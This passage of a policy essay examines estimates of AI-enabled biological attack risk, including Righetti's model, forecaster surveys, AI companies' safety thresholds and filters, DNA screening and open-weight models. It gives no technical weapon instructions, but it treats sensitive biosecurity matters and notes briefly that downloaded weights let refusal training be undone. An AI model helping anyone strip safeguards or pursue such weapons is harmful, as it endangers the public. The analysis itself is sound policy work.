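| Chance of an epidemic per year | 0.17% | 1.4% | 0.8% |

These results are somewhat higher than the published medians of 0.15 and 1.0 per cent, partly because several of the point values are closer to averages than to medians. For example, Righetti puts graduates' laboratory success at 1 per cent with an interval of 0.1 to 4 per cent, but a lognormal curve with that interval would have a median of about 0.6 per cent. Multiplying averages gives a higher answer than the median of the simulations.

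His report also gives three different figures for the share of non-PhDs who would overcome the practical obstacles: 33 per cent in the summary, 26 per cent in a table in the body, and 50 per cent in the text beside that table. Using 26 per cent gives a yearly chance of 0.16 per cent rising to 1.1 per cent, close to the published medians. Using 50 per cent gives 0.2 per cent rising to 2.0 per cent. These discrepancies don't change the general picture, but they suggest that the difference between 1.0 and 1.4 per cent means little.

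In the model's breakdown by group, PhDs account for about 70 per cent of successful releases at baseline, even though graduates outnumber them by more than a hundred to one. With AI, their share falls below 20 per cent. The present risk in this model comes mostly from embittered experts, while most of the risk AI adds comes from people who could not have carried out a release before.

Much of that added risk comes from assumptions that the laboratory trial in the scenario would not test. The next table shows the risk as the changes are added one at a time, with the rise in intent last.

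| Change in the AI scenario | Percentage points added to the yearly chance | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points more graduates succeed in a laboratory | 0.40 | 33% |
| PhDs' laboratory success doubles | 0.12 | 10% |
| Everybody else's laboratory success rises tenfold | 0.12 | 10% |
| Intent rate doubles for everyone except PhDs | 0.57 | 47% |

Only the first row follows from the trial. Nearly half of the increase depends on Righetti's guess that AI would double the intent rate of everyone except PhDs. One reviewer of his report considered raising the intent rate but decided it was "too speculative", and two others made similar comments.

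The order matters because willingness and ability are multiplied together. If the intent rate doubled while ability stayed the same, the yearly chance would rise by only 0.05 percentage points. Righetti found the same pattern when he varied the inputs for graduates. Expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year when he raised only their laboratory success to 10 per cent, and below 33,000 when he raised only their intent rate to 1 per million. When he raised both, they exceeded 100,000.

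### How many people lack only the knowledge?

Righetti doesn't give a figure for the knowledge-limited group, but his inputs imply one. At his intent rates, there would be about 26 attempts a decade if everybody knew how to make the weapons, and about nine would succeed at the practical success rates in his summary. Fewer than one of the nine would come from somebody who already has the skill, so nearly all would come from people who lack only the laboratory knowledge. The group is about as large as in the invented starting case.

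The estimate of nine people a decade may be too high, because Righetti's practical success rates describe people who have already succeeded in a laboratory. He thinks the rate for novices in general would be only about 20 per cent, which would reduce the group to five or six people a decade.

Without any rise in intent, AI adds about 0.3 releases a decade here, compared with 1.8 in the starting case, even though the groups are similar in size. About seven of the nine people have no science degree, and Righetti assumes that only one in a hundred such people would succeed even with AI. His inputs allow a much worse outcome than this scenario. If a system could teach all nine, there would be about nine releases a decade and, with a 20 per cent chance that each causes an epidemic, nearly two epidemics.

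### How much depends on the intent rate

Righetti's intervals for the intent rates of PhDs and graduates run from one-tenth to ten times his central estimates. The table varies the rate by the same factors in all three groups.

| Intent rate | Chance of an epidemic per year, baseline | With AI | Average wait with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of Righetti's | 0.02% | 0.14% | 730 years |
| Righetti's | 0.17% | 1.4% | 73 years |
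| Ten times Righetti's | 1.7% | 13% | 7 years |

The range with AI, 0.14 to 13 per cent, is almost the same as the interval he published for the whole model. So if he has misjudged all three groups in the same direction, uncertainty about intent alone could account for nearly all the uncertainty in the result.

AI makes an epidemic about eight times as likely in every row, so laboratory trials cannot show which row is right. An epidemic every 730 years would be terrible but a small addition to natural epidemics, while one every seven years would be among the worst problems in the world.

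### What other forecasters think

Righetti asked six subject experts and five superforecasters to review a draft and give their own estimates, and he tried to include people with different views. The experts included Kathleen Vogel, who studied how weapons scientists' know-how fades. The reviewers' median estimate was a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of an epidemic (interval 0.01 to 1 per cent), rising to 0.6 per cent with AI (0.1 to 3.3 per cent). They put expected deaths at 2,000 a year, rising to 8,000 with AI.

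These figures are close to Righetti's, but the reviewers had read his reasoning and numbers before giving their own, which probably moved their estimates closer to his. The reviewers also disagreed more than the medians suggest. On some inputs, two reviewers' 90 per cent intervals did not overlap. The median expert thought AI would enable about 350,000 people to produce a virus, roughly a third of Righetti's figure.

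The most damaging objection concerns the last two inputs, which Righetti keeps the same for everyone. One reviewer expected that biologists with doctorates could cause 100 to 1,000 times more harm than science graduates, partly because they would choose and handle a virus better. If a novice's release did only a hundredth as much harm as an expert's, AI would roughly double expected deaths instead of multiplying them by eight, and almost all of the increase would come from helping experts. The estimate therefore depends as much on whether novices could start a large epidemic as on whether they could make a virus.

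A larger survey produced similar estimates. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths would be in 2028. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's memo on the survey, the median expert said 0.3 per cent. The median estimate rose to 1.5 per cent if AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, and some other AI abilities had effects of about the same size.

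The survey and the model are not independent evidence. Righetti helped write the survey and based his model partly on its answers about how long attackers would persist, how often they would succeed and how many would try. He also recruited his five superforecasters from the people who had answered it well. He says he did not know the survey's overall risk estimate when he made his own estimate, which makes the agreement a little more meaningful. But if the respondents were wrong about how hard the laboratory work is, the mistake could affect both results.

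The two estimates also cover different events. The survey includes laboratory accidents, which Righetti leaves out. He thinks this may partly explain why his baseline is lower. But the survey's death threshold is ten times higher, which should make its figure lower than his.

OpenAI's o3 had matched the top team by April 2025, so the survey's condition was already met when the results came out. The median respondent had not expected this until after 2030. Taken literally, the experts' answers meant that the risk had already risen to 1.5 per cent. Yet when the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 77 forecasters later that year, for its study of the Active Site trial, their median for a similar outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3 per cent. The two groups were different, so the reason for the gap is uncertain. Perhaps the first group expected an AI system that could pass the test to be more useful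 in practice than o3 was.

Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the trial's result, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. The respondents expected 7 per cent of novices with AI to complete the core tasks if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11 per cent in 2030. Forecasters had underestimated how soon AI would match virologists on a written test and then overestimated how much it would help novices in a laboratory, so it's hard to say whether the new forecasts are more likely to be too high or too low.

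Both surveys also suggest that Righetti's model may overstate how much laboratory success raises the risk. In the 2025 survey, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a virus. In the later survey, the median was 1.3 per cent if half of the participants completed the trial's core tasks. With a 50 per cent success rate for graduates, Righetti's model gives a yearly chance of about 4 per cent from graduates alone, or 2 per cent if their intent rate stays the same. The surveys' higher death threshold explains some of this gap. The respondents may also have expected practical obstacles to stop more people, or fewer people to want to try.

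The median expert's estimate fell from 1.25 per cent to 0.4 per cent, almost back to the baseline, on the assumption that AI companies prevented users from getting round their models' restrictions and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

### Are the numbers worth having?

There is a good case against estimates like these, because nobody has ever carried out the attack that the model describes, so every input about attackers comes from analogy or opinion. The middle half of the 77 forecasters' first answers ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a 200-fold range. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, a summary of an earlier forecasting tournament, reports that participants disagreed about the base rates for most questions and about which period of history to use. Formal models don't settle these disputes either. Righetti mentions two analysts of nuclear terrorism,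 Matthew Bunn and John Mueller, who used similar models and reached vastly different conclusions.

The estimates also cannot be checked quickly against experience, because a decade without an epidemic is likely in both of Righetti's scenarios. The chance is 98.5 per cent at his baseline and 90 per cent in his AI scenario.

One reviewer worried that multiplying many uncertain numbers would compound any errors, and added, "I lose track of what I think as I work through". Righetti warned his reviewers that long chains of estimates produce answers that are too low, because people may treat linked steps as independent or hesitate to call any single step almost certain.

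A single average can also hide two very different possibilities. The experts in the 2025 survey split into two camps over whether a virus design that could start an epidemic exists. Righetti's estimate of 40 per cent is a compromise between them, but whether such a design exists does not vary from one attack to the next. If no known virus would work, then by his figures AI that only helps people copy known viruses adds almost no epidemics, however many people try. If one would, each release has about a 40 per cent chance of starting an epidemic (0.5 × 0.8), and the yearly chance with AI is nearly 3 per cent instead of 1.4 per cent. An attacker's first failure would also be a reason to expect later attempts to fail.

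Righetti replies that people have to make decisions about AI despite this uncertainty, and that an explicit model at least lets others see and dispute the assumptions. He published an interactive version in which readers can enter their own numbers. Any decision implies an estimate of the risk, even if no one states it. Suppose a company rejects a safeguard that would cost society $1 billion a year because it thinks the safeguard isn't worth the money. At $8.75 million per life, and counting only deaths, the company is assuming that the safeguard would save fewer than about 114 lives a year. If AI adds 12,000 expected deaths a year, preventing 1 per cent of them would justify the cost.

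This is a good answer to people who want no numbers, but it doesn't show that these numbers are right. The model is more useful for identifying which assumptions matter than for estimating the risk. It shows that intent matters more than almost anything that can be measured in a laboratory, and that a small rise in novices' ability can add more risk than a large rise in experts' ability if both groups can do similar harm. Large errors in the inputs would change the estimate of 1 per cent a year but not those conclusions, so anyone using the estimate should check whether they would make the same decision at 0.1 and at 10 per cent.

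### What the model leaves out

Righetti's model covers only lone actors who make a contagious virus themselves and release it on purpose. It leaves out terrorist organisations, states, laboratory accidents, attackers who steal or buy a pathogen, non-contagious agents such as anthrax, and chemical weapons. He chose a narrow threat so he could study it in depth, and he chose lone actors because AI could make the most difference to them.

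Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, a biosecurity researcher, argued in Time that the whole field is "overly focused" on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and pays significantly less attention to every other scenario. Mauroni, who thinks people exaggerate the danger of AI-made pandemics, approvingly quotes their complaint that this leaves threats from states and terrorist groups under-examined in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*. The criticism therefore appeals to sceptics as well as to people who are worried.

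The omission could matter a great deal for groups. An organisation like Aum can divide the work between scientists and people who handle money and premises, so its members don't each have to clear every hurdle. If the group already has experts, AI might raise its chance of success by fewer percentage points than a novice's, but the group would start with far more resources and determination. The model has no term for this, and adding one would require estimating how many such groups will exist, which may be even harder than estimating how many individuals would try.

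A model of chemical weapons would need no term for escalation into an epidemic, and it would probably estimate far fewer deaths. Killing 12,000 people a year would take about 860 attacks like the one on the Tokyo subway. But the model would have much better data on intent, because START's database contains hundreds of chemical events.

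## What should companies and governments do while the answer is uncertain?

AI companies release new models every few months, so they have had to choose safeguards without knowing how many would-be attackers lack only knowledge. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a capability threshold for chemical and biological weapons. The thresholds differ in whom they cover and what they measure, but all three make sense only if the number of such attackers is large enough to matter.

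### What the companies' rules assume

The table summarises the main thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| Company | Who gets the help | What the help makes possible | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Creating or obtaining a weapon that could do catastrophic damage, and deploying it | None given |
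| OpenAI | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Creating a known biological or chemical threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm on a severe scale | No generative AI |

None of the companies says how many people would attack if they could. OpenAI infers a "significantly increased likelihood and frequency" of terrorist attacks from a model's ability to help novices, but this follows only if some novices want to attack and have everything else they need. Google DeepMind's threshold refers to expected harm, which depends on intent, but its framework doesn't estimate intent. The framework lets the company consider how often people have tried to misuse similar models, so a record of few attempts could justify weaker safeguards. Because biological attacks are so rare, such a record would be weak evidence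 of low risk.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, criticises OpenAI's threshold because it could mean enabling anywhere from 0.01 per cent of novices to all of them. Among Righetti's 20 million science graduates, that range runs from 2,000 able people to 20 million. At his intent rate of 0.03 per million people a year, 2,000 people would make one attempt about every 17,000 years, and 20 million would make six a decade.

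Google DeepMind has changed its wording the most. In its 2024 framework, the company said that a lack of knowledge kept many biological threats beyond non-experts. Its 2026 threshold describes attackers by their resources instead, so it would also cover a trained biologist with little money. OpenAI still refers to novices in its definition, which it repeated almost word for word in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. In August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its older framework, but the reasons given in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) concern computer security rather than weapons.

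Anthropic has a second threshold, for weapons that nobody has made before. Anthropic (2026) revised it in May to better match the threat it had in mind. It now covers a model that could do the work of one of the world's few hundred leading specialists for a team that has millions of dollars and includes recent PhDs. In the policy, Anthropic calls scarce expertise "the primary barrier" to such weapons, a more definite claim about what attackers lack than any in the thresholds for beginners. This claim is debatable, since Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme had money and scientists but suffered from bad leadership and fear of the police as well as ignorance.

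OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also begun to consider smaller attacks. OpenAI's older framework counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. Its newer one includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Google DeepMind has added a lower level for attacks that would do "significant but not severe harm". These changes matter most for chemical weapons, which rarely kill thousands. But OpenAI's older framework prioritizes biological tests and uses their results to judge chemical risk too. Biological tests are a poor substitute for chemical ones because the two kinds of weapon require different skills.

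Anthropic admitted in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which Transformer quotes, that it had "a limited understanding of the threat actors", partly because it could not get access to restricted information.

### Who should have to prove what?

The companies have put the burden of proof about capability on themselves. Anthropic's third AI Safety Level, ASL-3, includes filters that block dangerous exchanges, checks on users who want exemptions, and stronger protection against theft of the model. Anthropic first applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the capability threshold. By Opus 4.6, it was citing the model's "demonstrated capabilities" as the reason. OpenAI has also treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had.

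The companies have no similar rule for intent. Someone who believes hardly anyone would use these weapons could accept all the companies' findings about capability and still think the safeguards pointless.

The usual reply is that even a small chance of a very large loss is worth spending money to reduce. Righetti says that the added harm in his AI scenario, 12,000 expected deaths or about $100 billion a year, would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The deaths do reach that definition's threshold of thousands, but $100 billion falls short of its threshold of hundreds of billions. The mean of Righetti's simulations, probably about 50,000 deaths or some $440 billion, would meet both.

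The two figures also measure different things. OpenAI's definition concerns how bad an event would be if it happened, while Righetti's figure is an average over many possible years, in most of which nothing happens. An epidemic that killed 2.5 million people would be severe harm whether its chance was one in a hundred or one in a million. To decide whether a safeguard is worthwhile, a company has to compare the expected loss it prevents with its cost. Righetti concludes only that such a model would probably need "some targeted mitigations".

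Karnofsky proposes "if-then commitments", in which a company promises specified safeguards if a model gains a particular ability. He thinks this could appeal both to people who expect the ability soon and to people who doubt it will arrive, since the doubters would expect to pay for little beyond testing. It is a good compromise between people who disagree about what AI will be able to do, but it doesn't settle disagreements about how many would-be attackers lack only knowledge. Once testing shows that a model has the ability, society pays for the full safeguards even if there are almost no such attackers.

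In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), Peppin and colleagues wanted more evidence first. They argued that a claim about AI and biological risk needs both a sound account of how the harm would happen and a reliable way to test it, and they found the existing studies immature and often speculative. Since then, Righetti has supplied a detailed account for one kind of attack, and Active Site has tested part of it in a laboratory, but intent remains largely untested. Even so, Bettelheim and Owens report in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (2026) that 70 per cent of more than 100 security specialists surveyed thought AI already meaningfully increases the risk of biological weapons or will within two to three years. The specialists' main concern was that AI would help less-skilled actors and states. The survey shows what specialists believe, but few of them can have seen data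 on how many people would attack.

Restrictions also hinder legitimate research, because a filter can't detect a user's purpose. A filter strict enough to stop the scientists in Anthropic's five cases would also stop vaccine researchers with the same questions. Anthropic concluded that it would need information about users' accounts and institutions to tell who is legitimate. It already exempts some trusted users from its filters. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* describes a programme, announced in May 2026, that helps trusted developers build defences against pandemics. Such schemes reduce the problem for a well-known university laboratory, but probably less for a student or a scientist at an institute the company doesn't know.

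An invented example shows how much the decision depends on intent. Suppose that AI-assisted biology would save 100,000 lives a year, and that filters prevent 1 per cent of that benefit, or 1,000 lives saved. If the filters also prevent half of the 12,000 deaths that AI adds in Righetti's scenario, they save 6,000 lives and are clearly worthwhile. If the intent rate is a tenth of his estimate, they save only 600 and do more harm than good. The break-even point is a sixth of his rate, or about one twenty-fifth if his mean is used instead of his median. His interval for science graduates extends down to a tenth of his central estimate, so the evidence on intent can't settle whether to use the filters, even if everyone agrees on how much benefit they would prevent.

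Peppin and colleagues are right that the evidence is thin, but it's equally thin for the claim that no would-be attackers lack only the knowledge. How much proof to demand before acting should depend on the consequences of guessing wrong. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* predicts that small-scale misuse will probably come first and be noticed, after which a company could withdraw the model. That makes waiting for better evidence defensible for chemical weapons and non-contagious agents, but with a contagious agent the first sign of misuse could be an epidemic. It therefore makes sense to start with a filter, which a company can loosen if it turns out to be unnecessary.

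### Measures that do not depend on AI

David Manheim told Transformer that the vast majority of what should be done about biological risk has "nothing to do with AI". Batalis agreed, saying that closing basic gaps in biosecurity would give "the most bang for our buck". They and others most often mention DNA synthesis screening. Companies make DNA to order for researchers, and those that screen compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check flagged customers. This makes materials harder to get, regardless of where an attacker learned to use them.

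The next table compares filters and screening in the invented starting case, where 100 people are willing, ten of them would persist and get the materials, and AI raises the share who know enough from 2 to 20 per cent. Suppose filters halve that increase, so the share who know enough reaches only 11 per cent, and screening halves the share who get the materials.

| Invented case | Neither | Filters | Screening | Both |
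|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI teaches as in the starting case | 2.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.55 |
| AI teaches nothing | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Only one willing person | 0.02 | 0.011 | 0.01 | 0.0055 |
| One persistent expert who already knows how | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The numbers in the table are successful attacks per decade. Screening halves them in every row, whereas filters reduce them only where AI would have taught an attacker something. That is a strong argument for screening when nobody knows what attackers lack. But the row for experts overstates its benefit, because an expert with a respectable job may look like any other customer or may already work with the agent, as Bruce Ivins did. When only one person is willing to attack, neither measure prevents much, and the choice depends mainly on which is cheaper.

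Public health is an even safer investment. Quick detection of outbreaks and rapid production of vaccines reduce deaths from any epidemic, whatever its cause. They would be worth paying for even if nobody ever attacked, because natural epidemics will keep occurring. Yet according to Transformer, the United States government laid off nearly a quarter of its health department's staff in 2025.

DNA screening and vaccines don't help against chemical weapons. The nearest equivalents are controls on precursor chemicals and good emergency medicine. Delivery was Aum's weak point with sarin, so company tests and filters should also cover advice on carrying out an attack. Jasper Götting told Transformer that delivery is less well understood than production, and most tests of AI and biological weapons focus on laboratory work.

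Governments have been slow to make screening compulsory. In October 2023 President Biden ordered federally funded researchers in the United States to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen, starting in 2025. President Trump rescinded the order and issued another, which would have extended the requirement to researchers without federal money, but the deadline for a new framework passed without one. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar then introduced a bill to require screening. When Transformer published its article in early 2026, American law still did not require anyone to screen. The British government issued voluntary guidance in October 2024. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act with screening duties in December 2025, but the European Parliament and the member states must adopt it before it becomes binding.

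These delays are the main weakness in relying on measures outside AI. An AI company can add a filter to its own model within weeks, but it can't force DNA suppliers to screen orders or rebuild a health department. Filters and outside measures barely compete for money, since filters are mostly funded by companies and outside measures by governments. They may compete for attention, and AI companies have an obvious interest in the view that the solution lies elsewhere.

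Manheim suggests that companies leave the microbiology of infectious diseases out of models' training data altogether. That would make the models less useful for some research, but he thinks it would also "make them very hard to misuse", and he suspects the trade is worth it. Many biologists would presumably disagree, because the models would be less useful to people who work on vaccines and treatments.

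The survey by Williams and colleagues doesn't show whether AI safeguards or compulsory screening would do more, because the forecasters judged the two as a package.

### Models that anyone can download

Filters work only while people have to use a model through its developer. Karnofsky explains that anyone with a model's weights can undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests, so the companies' thresholds call for protection against theft as well as filters. Google DeepMind recommends fairly strong but not exceptional security for its weapons threshold, reasoning that the attackers who would gain most from the model are unlikely to be able to steal it. That reasoning doesn't apply if a developer publishes the weights, because those attackers would no longer need to steal them.

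One company's refusals therefore achieve less once an equally capable open model exists, though they still stop people who don't know about the open model or can't run it. If open models reach a given ability a year after closed ones, filters on the closed models postpone the added risk by a year. In the invented starting case, that delay prevents an expected 0.18 successful attacks. In Righetti's AI scenario, it prevents about 12,000 expected deaths if the filters work perfectly. A government could use the year to make screening compulsory.

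The companies have adjusted their policies to account for their rivals. Google DeepMind reasons that releasing a model probably adds little risk if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI said it would consider releasing even a model with what it called "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever others did. It argued that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

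Anthropic did keep some commitments that don't depend on competitors. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that these include protections of at least ASL-3 for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds. The company also says it will acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from rivals' models. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on an argument about rivals, the board and a separate oversight trust must approve the risk report. These checks are useful, but Anthropic runs them itself.

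Each of these policies is reasonable for one company, but together they make everyone's protection depend on the least careful developer. Only governments can set a minimum level of protection for all developers, and even they can't easily enforce it abroad. Anthropic recommends that outside bodies judge developers' safety arguments and that countries align their rules. In the United States, AI companies consult federal officials voluntarily, and Bettelheim and Owens report growing calls for the government to review new models and set safety standards.

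Companies should need stronger evidence of safety to release a model's weights than to offer the model as a service, because a release can't be undone. Google DeepMind's framework allows an open release if the company judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. Someone outside the company should check that judgement if the model could guide a beginner towards making a contagious biological weapon.

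Similar problems arise with biological design tools, specialised AI programs that can predict a protein's shape or suggest new proteins. Most are open source. Transformer cites a study by RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, which found that the tools with more potential for misuse were no less openly available than the rest. These tools mostly help people who already have expertise. Transformer's reporter, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, got lost in the results from one of them. But Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience expects that within a few years AI agents will run such tools and explain the results in plain language. Beginners would then need an agent to use the tools, so safeguards on agents could do some good even if the tools stay open. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, recommends limiting access to the riskier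 tools to verified users.

### What would change people's minds

Karnofsky describes an experiment that could test the danger from beginners without waiting for better AI. Volunteers would attempt harmless laboratory tasks while a human expert, standing in for a future model, advised them through a messaging app. If the volunteers still mostly failed, people who want strict filters to stop beginners would have much less reason to worry, since a chatbot would have to coach better than the expert to make a difference. If they mostly succeeded, anyone who relies on tacit knowledge as a barrier should reconsider. Tests were under way when Karnofsky wrote, but he could not share the details.

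Such a result still wouldn't persuade someone whose doubts are about intent. That person would need to see real cases in which a plotter had money, materials and somewhere to work, but gave up because the science was too hard. AI companies could help find such cases. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* says the company may investigate users who misuse its models and, in egregious cases, notify the police. If investigators recorded what else each of those users had or lacked, researchers would learn more about people who lack only the knowledge from a few years of cases than from another written test of a model.

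People who favour precaution should become less cautious if intelligence files showed that nearly everyone who looked into these weapons had lost interest or preferred a bomb. For contagious agents, they could reasonably stay cautious for a long time, because no file could rule out one attempt in a century. Evidence about how filters affect legitimate research might change their minds sooner. Companies could publish how often their filters block legitimate biologists and how long those biologists wait for an exemption. If the waits were delaying vaccine research, even a cautious person might accept looser filters.

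Manheim and Batalis would have reason to rank AI higher on their list if a laboratory trial found that a current model raised beginners' success rate by tens of percentage points, or if governments kept screening voluntary. They would have reason to rank it lower if every major country required suppliers to screen orders and independent tests showed that suppliers caught nearly all the dangerous ones.

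Governments could supply the most useful evidence with little difficulty. They hold the restricted information that Anthropic says it lacks, and a security service could give the companies rough totals of plotters and their reasons for giving up, without naming anyone.
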